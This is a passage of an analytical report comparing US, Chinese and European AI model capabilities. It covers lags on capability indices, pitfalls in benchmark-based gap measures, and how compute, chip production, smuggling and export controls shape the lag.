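The slope sets how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar capability. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A lead of ten ECI points therefore multiplies the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI, whereas a given lead on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

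Epoch also sets no weights by hand. The fit estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. It doesn't use release dates, so nothing in the method forces newer models to score higher. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range relative to those two. The scale has no maximum. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

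On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The range is wide partly because the lag grows between releases. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 in late July 2025. That put it between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the end of March, and OpenAI's o3, from mid-April, so the lag was three to four months. The leading Chinese releases after that scored much the same: 145.3 for Qwen3-Max in September, 145.1 for Kimi K2 Thinking in November and 144.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. By the start of December, American developers had been past that level for seven and a half months, so the lag had roughly doubled.

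Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones (models whose weights the developer keeps private) by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this gap does not measure China's lag, because the open-weight group excludes closed Chinese models and includes American ones.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At that rate, the average lead of 8 points would take about seven months to close. The average lag can be only four months because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a leader makes a large jump, its lead in points is big, but the follower's score may still match a model that the leader released quite recently.

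More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate version of the index that covers only cybersecurity. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* appears to describe this result incorrectly when it says an Epoch report found a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The article's headline figure of nine months is a projection of how far Chinese models might fall behind, not a measurement of the current gap.

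Other reported lags also apply only to cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity tasks, after earlier measuring a lag of six to ten months for older open-weight models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. Item response theory makes this possible because models with fuller test records were also run on that benchmark, but relying on a single benchmark gives the estimate a much wider margin of error.

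Qian reads the ECI as showing that China is nowhere close to catching up in general capability. Whether seven months counts as close depends on what someone wants to do with the lead. With a seven-month lead, the leader could pause for three months and stay ahead if the rival kept its previous pace, but it could not take the extra year or two that Amodei hopes a slowdown might provide.

### Looking back and looking forward

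All of these lags are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. It is less certain because it requires a forecast.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated how far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, was behind American frontier models. Using early results from Epoch and Moonshot, scaling01 calculated an ECI score of 155.5 for K3. The closest American frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored lower, and GPT-5.4-Pro, which scored higher. This gives a lag of between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The best single figure is 5.3 months, because K3's score was much closer to that of GPT-5.3-Codex, the older model.

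Fitting a trend line to each country's frontier models gives a gap of 6.1 months instead. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on the timing of individual releases, though they can hide a real change in pace.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Epoch had not scored Mythos, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the Mythos launch. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026.

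| Estimate by scaling01 | Central lag | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, from neighbouring American models | 5.3 months | 4.4–5.3 |
| Backward, from the two trend lines | 6.1 months | not given |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, China's trend | 11 months | 8.7–14.4 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 months | 7.1–10.6 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, Z.ai's trend | 8.8 months | 6.6–12.5 |

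The forward figures count from the launch of Mythos, three months before K3 came out. Counted from K3's release, the remaining wait was between five and eight months.

The gaps diverge because the leader covered the last stretch quickly. American developers went from K3's level in early February to Mythos Preview's level in early April, a rise of about 5.5 points in two months. scaling01 expects Chinese developers to take five to eight months over the same stretch. The lag at the higher level is the lag at the lower level, plus the follower's time over the stretch, minus the leader's time:

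5.3 + 5.3 − 2.0 = 8.6 months (Moonshot's trend)

5.3 + 7.7 − 2.0 = 11.0 months (China's trend)

At the usual 14 points a year, the American frontier would have needed almost five months to gain those 5.5 points. So the long forward-looking gap comes from comparing an unusually large American jump with steady Chinese progress. A Chinese developer might also make a large jump and reach that level sooner than the trend lines imply.

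The scores are uncertain too. K3's 90% range runs from 153.9 to 158.2. At the bottom of that range, it would be level with Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, and its backward-looking gap would be eight months instead of five. Mythos Preview's range runs from 158 to 166, but scaling01's ranges for the forward-looking gap hold Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161. If only that score changes and Moonshot improves at 13.8 points a year, the forward-looking gap would be about six months at a score of 158 and 13 months at 166.

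The forward-looking gap is more useful for the slowdown question. If American developers had stopped at Mythos Preview's level in April 2026 and Chinese developers had continued on trend, a Chinese model would have caught up in about 9 to 11 months. Someone relying on the backward-looking gap would have expected it to take about five months.

The lag L in the earlier notation is different again, because it is the lag at AGI, which neither side has reached. Using today's gap for L assumes that the gap will stay about the same until AGI. scaling01's ECI trend lines never cross, which gives some reason to doubt that the gap will shrink, but they cover only a few years of releases.

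### Rival companies in the United States

The same index shows much smaller and less stable gaps among American companies. Combining Epoch's scores with scaling01's gives this record of which company held the highest score:

| Company in the lead | From | Until | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | End of March 2025 | 6.6 months |
| Google DeepMind | End of March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | 16 days |
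| OpenAI | Mid-April 2025 | Mid-November 2025 | 7 months |
| Google DeepMind | Mid-November 2025 | Early February 2026 | About 2.5 months |
| OpenAI | Early February 2026 | April or June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Anthropic | April or June 2026 | | |

The lead changed hands about five times in 21 months, and no company kept it for much longer than seven months. The last change is the least certain. Anthropic took the lead in April if Mythos Preview counts, or apparently in June, with Claude Fable 5's score of 160, if only models with a published ECI score count. xAI may also have taken the lead in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 147.4 against 147.1 for OpenAI's o3, but that gap is smaller than Epoch's margin of error of about two points either way.

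A lag between companies can reverse quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored in August, so Anthropic was about three and a half months behind. Within seven months it was apparently ahead. Its scores also rose at the fastest rate scaling01 measured, 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without, compared with 14 for OpenAI.

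A country's lead also doesn't mean that all its companies are ahead. For about two months in the summer of 2025, Alibaba's best score, 145.3, was higher than Anthropic's, 143.8. The ranges for the two models overlap heavily, and Anthropic may have been stronger at particular kinds of work in ways a general index couldn't show. But the gap between the United States and China is measured between the best model in each country, so it can be seven months while some American companies are level with their Chinese competitors.

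If an American company wants to estimate whether a domestic rival will reach AGI first, this record suggests a lag centred near zero, with a spread of several months either way. The US lead over China has been steadier, because whenever one American company fell behind, another was in front.

### Europe

The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large language models. Epoch's table gives Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, a score of 134.9. That is between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, so Mistral was about 8 to 10.5 months behind the American frontier. It was also behind China, since DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.3 in January 2025.

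Mistral's lag could have been much longer, because the range for its score goes down to 124.9. That is slightly below the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and would mean a lag of more than two years. At the top of the range, Mistral is still about eight months behind. One model from May 2025 is also weak evidence about Europe's position in late 2026. scaling01 leaves Europe out of the comparison, arguing that the region has the money and talent but has not shown any serious interest in competing.

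How far Europe is behind also depends on whether Google DeepMind's models count as American or British. The company has an American owner, and Epoch lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Epoch counts them as American when it says that every frontier model has come from the United States. If they counted as British, Europe would have held the highest score in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out.

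## Why measures of the gap disagree

Lags of several months seem to conflict with some 2026 headlines. In April, Stanford University researchers reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". About two weeks later, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* suggested that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 might have eliminated that eight-month lead. Some of the disagreement arises because these claims concern different models at different dates. Much of the rest comes from how people measured the gap.

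### Percentages of a rating

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, put the American lead at 2.7%. The figure uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, known as Elo ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points:

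39 / 1,464 ≈ 2.7%

So the 2.7% is a share of the Chinese model's rating. The same report gives a 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because one is a share of the higher rating and the other is a share of the lower.

Neither division means anything, because the zero is arbitrary on both the Elo scale and CAISI's. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating, or subtract 1,000, and the ratings would still predict the same votes, but the American lead would become 1.6% in the first case and 8.4% in the second.

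Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. On the usual Elo scale, 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the chance that a voter prefers the model with a 39-point lead is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Excluding ties, voters would pick Opus over Dola-Seed about 56% of the time. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the top American model, voters would have picked the American model 50.7% of the time.

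A 56% share of votes is a small lead in popularity with voters, which can differ from a lead in ability. When two models both answer an easy question well, the vote depends on taste. The more easy questions people ask, the closer the ratings get, even if one model is far better at hard work. Stanford HAI also cites research arguing that developers can raise their rating by testing variants privately or by training on data from Arena.

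A 400-point difference means a tenfold change in odds on both CAISI's scale and Arena's, but CAISI's odds are of solving a task and Arena's are of winning a vote. V4's 460-point deficit on CAISI's scale is therefore not comparable with the 39-point gap on Arena's.

The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and concluded that the gap had collapsed. The 2023 figures are differences in benchmark scores and the 2026 figure is a share of a rating, so the difference between them is meaningless. The gap on Arena itself did narrow after 2023, but a reader can't tell by how much from these figures.

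Percentages from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, have a better basis. The newspaper Mint reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the Chinese shortfall at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The last figure appears to come from the LiveBench benchmark, where V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.8% of the leader's score. This percentage isn't arbitrary, because a score of zero on a test has a real meaning.

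It can still mislead because, as with V4 and GPT-5.5 on the mathematics tests, scores bunch together near the top. Suppose the leader always has twice the follower's odds of solving a task:

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Shortfall, as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% |

The shortfall almost disappears here, although the follower has gained no ground. If all three of Bloomberg's figures come from LiveBench, this doesn't fully explain its series. With the leader at 83.4 and the follower 15% lower, the leader's odds would be about twice the follower's. The ratio is now about 1.2, so DeepSeek gained ground on that test. But it ranked sixth on LiveBench, and three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese. Bloomberg Intelligence warns that rankings can shift fast and that a smaller gap doesn't mean Chinese companies will take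 the lead.

### Which tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of about two months instead of the eight that CAISI found. Both could have reported their scores accurately, because CAISI's own results would support either conclusion, depending on which tests a reader picks:

| Test | Subject | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
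| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% |

On the five science and mathematics tests, V4 averages 91% and Opus 89%. On the other four, V4 averages 49% and Opus 62%. If a developer published only the first five rows, the table would be accurate but would show V4 slightly ahead.

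Because CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. Two of them, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, use questions that are not public. In software, V4 was five points behind Opus on the public test and 16 points behind on PortBench. V4 may have seen the public questions, or similar ones, in training, or it may just be worse at the kind of work PortBench requires. The cybersecurity test slightly favours the second explanation, since CAISI built it from challenges on an existing university platform and V4 did badly there too.

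American and Chinese developers both tend to report higher scores than independent evaluators do. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) matched 194 scores that developers had reported with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese developers. So there is little reason to discount DeepSeek's figures while accepting OpenAI's. SPAR also measured the American lead with three metrics and got results from 1.4% to 6.8%.

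CAISI is an awkward judge because it is an American agency comparing American models with foreign ones. It isn't obvious which result would suit its government, because a long American lead makes American policy look successful, while a short one helps anyone who wants tighter export controls.

CAISI's methods address part of the objection. It chose the tests in advance. It also ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to have held the model back. It published results that favour DeepSeek, including that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The average lag on Epoch AI's index, which no government runs, is only a month shorter than CAISI's estimate.

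The choice of subjects is harder to defend. CAISI gave cybersecurity, software engineering and abstract reasoning three-fifths of the total, and V4 is weakest in those subjects. It had good reason to include them, since few people would call a system AGI if it could only pass science and mathematics exams. But a list fixed in advance isn't necessarily neutral. PortBench, like every held-out test, also keeps its questions secret so that they stay out of training data, which stops outsiders from checking them.

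### Which skills

Kimi K3 did very well on some rankings within hours of its release. According to Axios, it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it came first on Arena's leaderboard for web development. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third overall but first on a test of routine business tasks across several apps. On launch day, Axios warned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability in real work.

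A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's cybersecurity skills, with very different results. One part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven out of ten. The testers based their overall estimate on 41 tasks. K3 achieved the most serious outcome on none of them, while the best American models achieved it on about 20.

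The testers turned off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair, though the testers called it preliminary and ran only a few tests. The simulated network had no active defenders, which makes the results a weaker guide to real attacks but matters much less for ranking the models.

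Chinese models are not always weak in cybersecurity. In October, 박 (2026) reported in the South Korean press, in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, that a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity index, with a 57% success rate. DeepSeek may have improved quickly, or the index may measure different skills from the British and American tests.

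These differences matter because AGI requires nearly every skill. Suppose a rival is level with the leader in web programming, six months behind in science and a year behind in long unsupervised projects. Its average lag is six months. But if long projects are the last skill both developers master, the rival will reach AGI a year after the leader, assuming the lags stay the same. First place on a web-development leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about who is close to AGI. Tests that require long chains of steps are probably more informative, even in a narrow field like cybersecurity.

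### New tests and new models

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which journalists often cite to show how far China is behind. The company keeps changing the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 52 in April, and by July the company had it at 44. The score fell because the company had moved to version 4.1 of the index, not because the model had got worse.

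The leading American and Chinese scores in 2026 were:

| When | Index version | Top score | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| 26 October | 4.3 | 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| End of October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
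| Late November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Part of the swing between July and September came from the tests alone. Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 in July and six points behind in September, when the newsletter The Code reproduced the company's results for version 4.3.

The swing in the autumn was much larger. 박 reported on 26 October that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader. Within days, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, and ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported a gap of 12 points. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported a gap of 18. The gap had grown by 15 points in about a month. Nine of those points came from the change of tests. The other six came from a new American model, which raised the top score by seven points while Kimi gained one.

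ITHome attributes the nine points mainly to private questions, which remove the gains developers had made by optimising for public ones. Artificial Analysis did raise the share of its index with private questions or answers, from 45% in version 4.3 to 60% in version 5. But the two tests that ITHome identifies as having the widest gaps are both public, according to the Artificial Analysis methodology. One is HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 68%. That test makes up a tenth of the index, so it alone accounts for about three of the 12 points. The other covers scientific work at a computer, on which Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

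Harder tests, as well as private ones, must therefore explain some of the change. Omniscience, a test that penalises made-up answers, doesn't explain it. Tom's Hardware cites Omniscience as one of the added benchmarks behind the change, but version 4.3 already included it at the same weight.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 67% on one of the coding tests in version 5, the highest of any model. An index made mostly of similar tests would have shown China in the lead.

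No single version is the correct one, but version 5 is probably the better guide to AGI because it relies more on long tasks and less on published questions. However, a chart that joined a version 4.3 score to a version 5 score would show China's position collapsing within a week, even though its models had not changed. To avoid this, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index that puts models since November 2022 on one scale. Globaia, a website that charts the race, switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. Even Epoch's older scores can move by a few points when it adds data and refits the index.

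### Release dates

CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so it misses the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, existed before Anthropic launched it. If the leader waits a months between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits b months, then

true lag = lag between releases + a − b

If a follower releases its model eight months after the leader, but the leader waited three months before releasing its finished model and the follower waited only one, the true lag is ten months. The lag between releases equals the true lag when both wait equally long, and overstates it when the follower waits longer.

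A leader might also withhold a model altogether, and the lag between released models could then shrink to nothing while the real lag grew. A Chinese developer could also have something better than it has shown, which would make the real lag shorter than it appears. Outsiders can't see a or b for most models, so a careful estimate needs a margin of perhaps a few months. That margin should probably be wider on the side of a longer American lead while American developers are wary of releasing their strongest systems.

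The measured gap between open-weight and closed models can also depend on what counts as "released". When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out, anyone could pay to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. ITHome notes that the best model with published weights scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader. Counting Kimi reduced the gap to 12 points. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, so the gap based on published weights could fall by 14 points by then without any change in the models' abilities.

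### Effort and cost

Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how long they work on a problem before answering. Changing it can move a score by more than the gap between the two countries. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points on version 5 of the index between its low and maximum settings, while its cost rose from $0.98 to $10.04 per task. It was 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro at maximum effort, but at low effort it would score about 35, 11 points below Kimi.

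A ranking can also depend on what the tester holds constant. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, while Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 and scored three points higher. A customer could therefore buy nearly three attempts by K3 for the price of one by Fable, which helps if the customer can tell which attempt succeeded. Artificial Analysis also found that K3 was slower, taking 56 minutes per task on a test of long business projects, about two and a half times as long as Fable.

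CAISI gave every model the same budget of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), weighted by type. The budget was a million tokens for each PortBench or cybersecurity task and half a million for each SWE-Bench Verified task. A model that needs more than its budget fails the task, even if it would eventually have solved it. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' and gives token budgets as one likely reason.

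The maximum setting is the right one to compare when the question is who will first build AGI at any price. Cost per task matters to a country that wants millions of copies at work, and Chinese models have often looked better on that measure than their rank suggests.

### How to read a gap figure

A figure for the gap depends on which two models it compares, on which tests, and at what cost. Percentages of a rating are not useful, and two gaps are comparable only if the tests stayed the same. An estimate of when a rival will reach AGI should use a lag in months, measured on tests that include private questions and long tasks, with a margin of a few months either way for models that nobody outside their developers has seen.

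## Chips, money, people and electricity

Whether the lag measured so far will last depends on the resources each side can put into its next models. The most important is computing power (compute), which comes from the specialised chips that train and run AI systems.

### From a shortage of chips to a lag

Suppose that building AGI takes a fixed amount of effective compute, that the leader has R times as much as the follower, and that both sides' effective compute grows by the same factor g each year. When the leader reaches the required amount, the follower still has to multiply its own by R. After L years of growth it will have multiplied it by g^L, so it arrives when

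g^L = R, or L = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a leader with ten times the follower's chips and equally good methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, g is 15, and the follower arrives 0.85 years later, or about 10 months. If g is 30, the lag is about 8 months.

Because of the logarithm, each halving of the follower's compute adds the same delay, about three months when g is 15. A follower with half the leader's chips is three months behind, and one with a quarter is six months behind. This helps explain why American companies, which can all buy the same chips, stay so close together.

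A growth factor of 15 may be too high for the coming years. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single developer's compute can grow faster if it takes a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may do so for a few years, after which further growth would require an economic transformation. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and methods still improved threefold, g would fall from 15 to 7.5, and making up for a tenfold shortage of chips would take longer, almost 14 months.

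The formula fails if the two sides grow at different rates. If the leader grows by g₁ a year and reaches AGI T years from now, while the follower grows by g₂, the lag becomes

L = ln R / ln g₂ + T (ln g₁ / ln g₂ − 1)

Suppose R is 10 today and AGI is three years away. If the follower's compute grows fivefold a year, the lag is 10 months. The lag rises to 14 months if the follower's compute grows fourfold a year, and falls to about 7 months if it grows sixfold.

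R should also include only the compute used to build better models, because developers use many of their chips to serve customers. If the leader spends half its compute on research and training and the follower spends 80%, a tenfold advantage in chips becomes an advantage of about sixfold in research and training compute, and the lag falls to about 8 months. Chinese developers probably have less serving to do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, and other people can run open-weight models on their own machines.

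The follower can also shorten the lag with better methods. If they get twice as much out of each chip, R falls from 10 to 5 and the lag falls to 7 months. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese developers have had to find more efficient methods because they lack chips. For example, many of their models use only a small part of the network for each word they process. But Chinese developers publish much of this work, so American companies can adopt it and the advantage may not last.

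Training runs give a rough check on the formula. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists the largest known runs of 2025. xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 33. With g at 15, that implies a lag of almost 16 months, but the average lag on Epoch's index was seven. A seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only about 5, so something made up for the remaining factor of nearly seven in computing. Better Chinese methods and learning from American models may each account for part of it. xAI may also have used its chips inefficiently, since Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3.

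### How much compute each country has

Estimates of R vary because they count different things. Epoch AI's figures for chips, clusters and production, with Luong's for training, give these ratios:

| What is compared | Date | US-to-China ratio | Lag if g is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters (about 75% and 15%) | May 2025 | 5 | 7 months |
| AI chips that ended up in each country (72% and about 10%) | 2022 to 2026 | 7 | 9 months |
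| Chips owned by five American companies and by all Chinese companies (71% and just over 5%) | End of 2025 | 14 | 12 months |
| Chips produced by Nvidia and by Huawei | 2026 | 26 | 14 months |
| Largest known training run | 2025 | 33 | 16 months |

Epoch AI's cluster figures probably understate China's share because Chinese companies reveal little about their data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese data as a lower bound. The ownership figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leave out smuggled chips.

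A chip's location also doesn't reliably show who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many systems can be rented over the internet, so a Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia. A country's total number of chips differs, too, from the number its best developer has. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, write that the Chinese industry splits its chips among dozens of developers. If China concentrated them in one company, R would fall even if the country got no new chips.

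The Nvidia and Huawei row compares a year's production, whereas the rows above it compare stocks of chips, so it is a better guide to where the ratio is heading. It exaggerates the difference between the countries, because Nvidia sells all over the world and Huawei isn't China's only supplier. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output went to the United States and China got only Huawei's output, the ratio for new chips would be 19. The overall ratio would then rise from 7 towards 19 as new chips came to outnumber old ones. At 19, the lag would be 13 months.

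### Huawei's memory problem

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million of them that year, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, its output would be equivalent to 23 million Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022, and Huawei's to 880,000. On these estimates, Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

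An AI chip combines a logic part, which calculates, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. China is short of both. American-led export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. As a result, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

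Huawei is already designing around the shortage. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 of a newer model also use smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

To see what China could sustain alone, Epoch counted only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte:

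73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028, Chinese memory production should have grown enough to cut Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory supply to a factor of 11. But Nvidia's newer chips will get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so Nvidia will still produce about 100 times as much compute. Huawei would make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could buy at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

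These forecasts depend on estimates of factory yields and on chips that nobody has built yet, but even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Nvidia's output would still be more than 20 times Huawei's domestically supplied output. The gap is smaller for running models than for training them, because running them depends more on memory speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

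Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many more of them. Nvidia's standard high-speed system links 72 chips, and Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026. At that size, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so performance depends on how well the software divides the work. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Epoch AI adds that Huawei had sent engineers to help and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

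The food-delivery company Meituan has claimed to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can already support large training runs, although the number of chips would still limit how many runs China could do.

### Buying, smuggling and renting

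Chinese developers also get American chips by three other routes. The legal one widened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had by default refused sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip with the H100's processing speed and more memory. It now considers these sales case by case.

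The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against loosening the controls. It calculates that a hypothetical sale of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so the national shares above imply about 14.4 million in the United States and 2 million in China. If the American stock stayed the same, adding three million to China's would, by the formula, cut R from about 7 to 3 and the lag from 9 months to 5. The American stock would keep growing, so the true effect would be smaller.

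Smuggling already supplies a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate, based partly on criminal indictments and news reports, is that China obtained 660,000 H100-equivalents this way through 2025, about a third of its total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also support a large flow. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

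China would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the low end of the range, for a lag of just under 10 months, and 2.9 million at the high end, for a lag of 7 months. Even this wide range changes the lag by only about three months. Completely stopping the smuggling would matter more over time, because it would also slow China's growth.

Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting them was largely legal until late 2026. In May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop what they were already doing.

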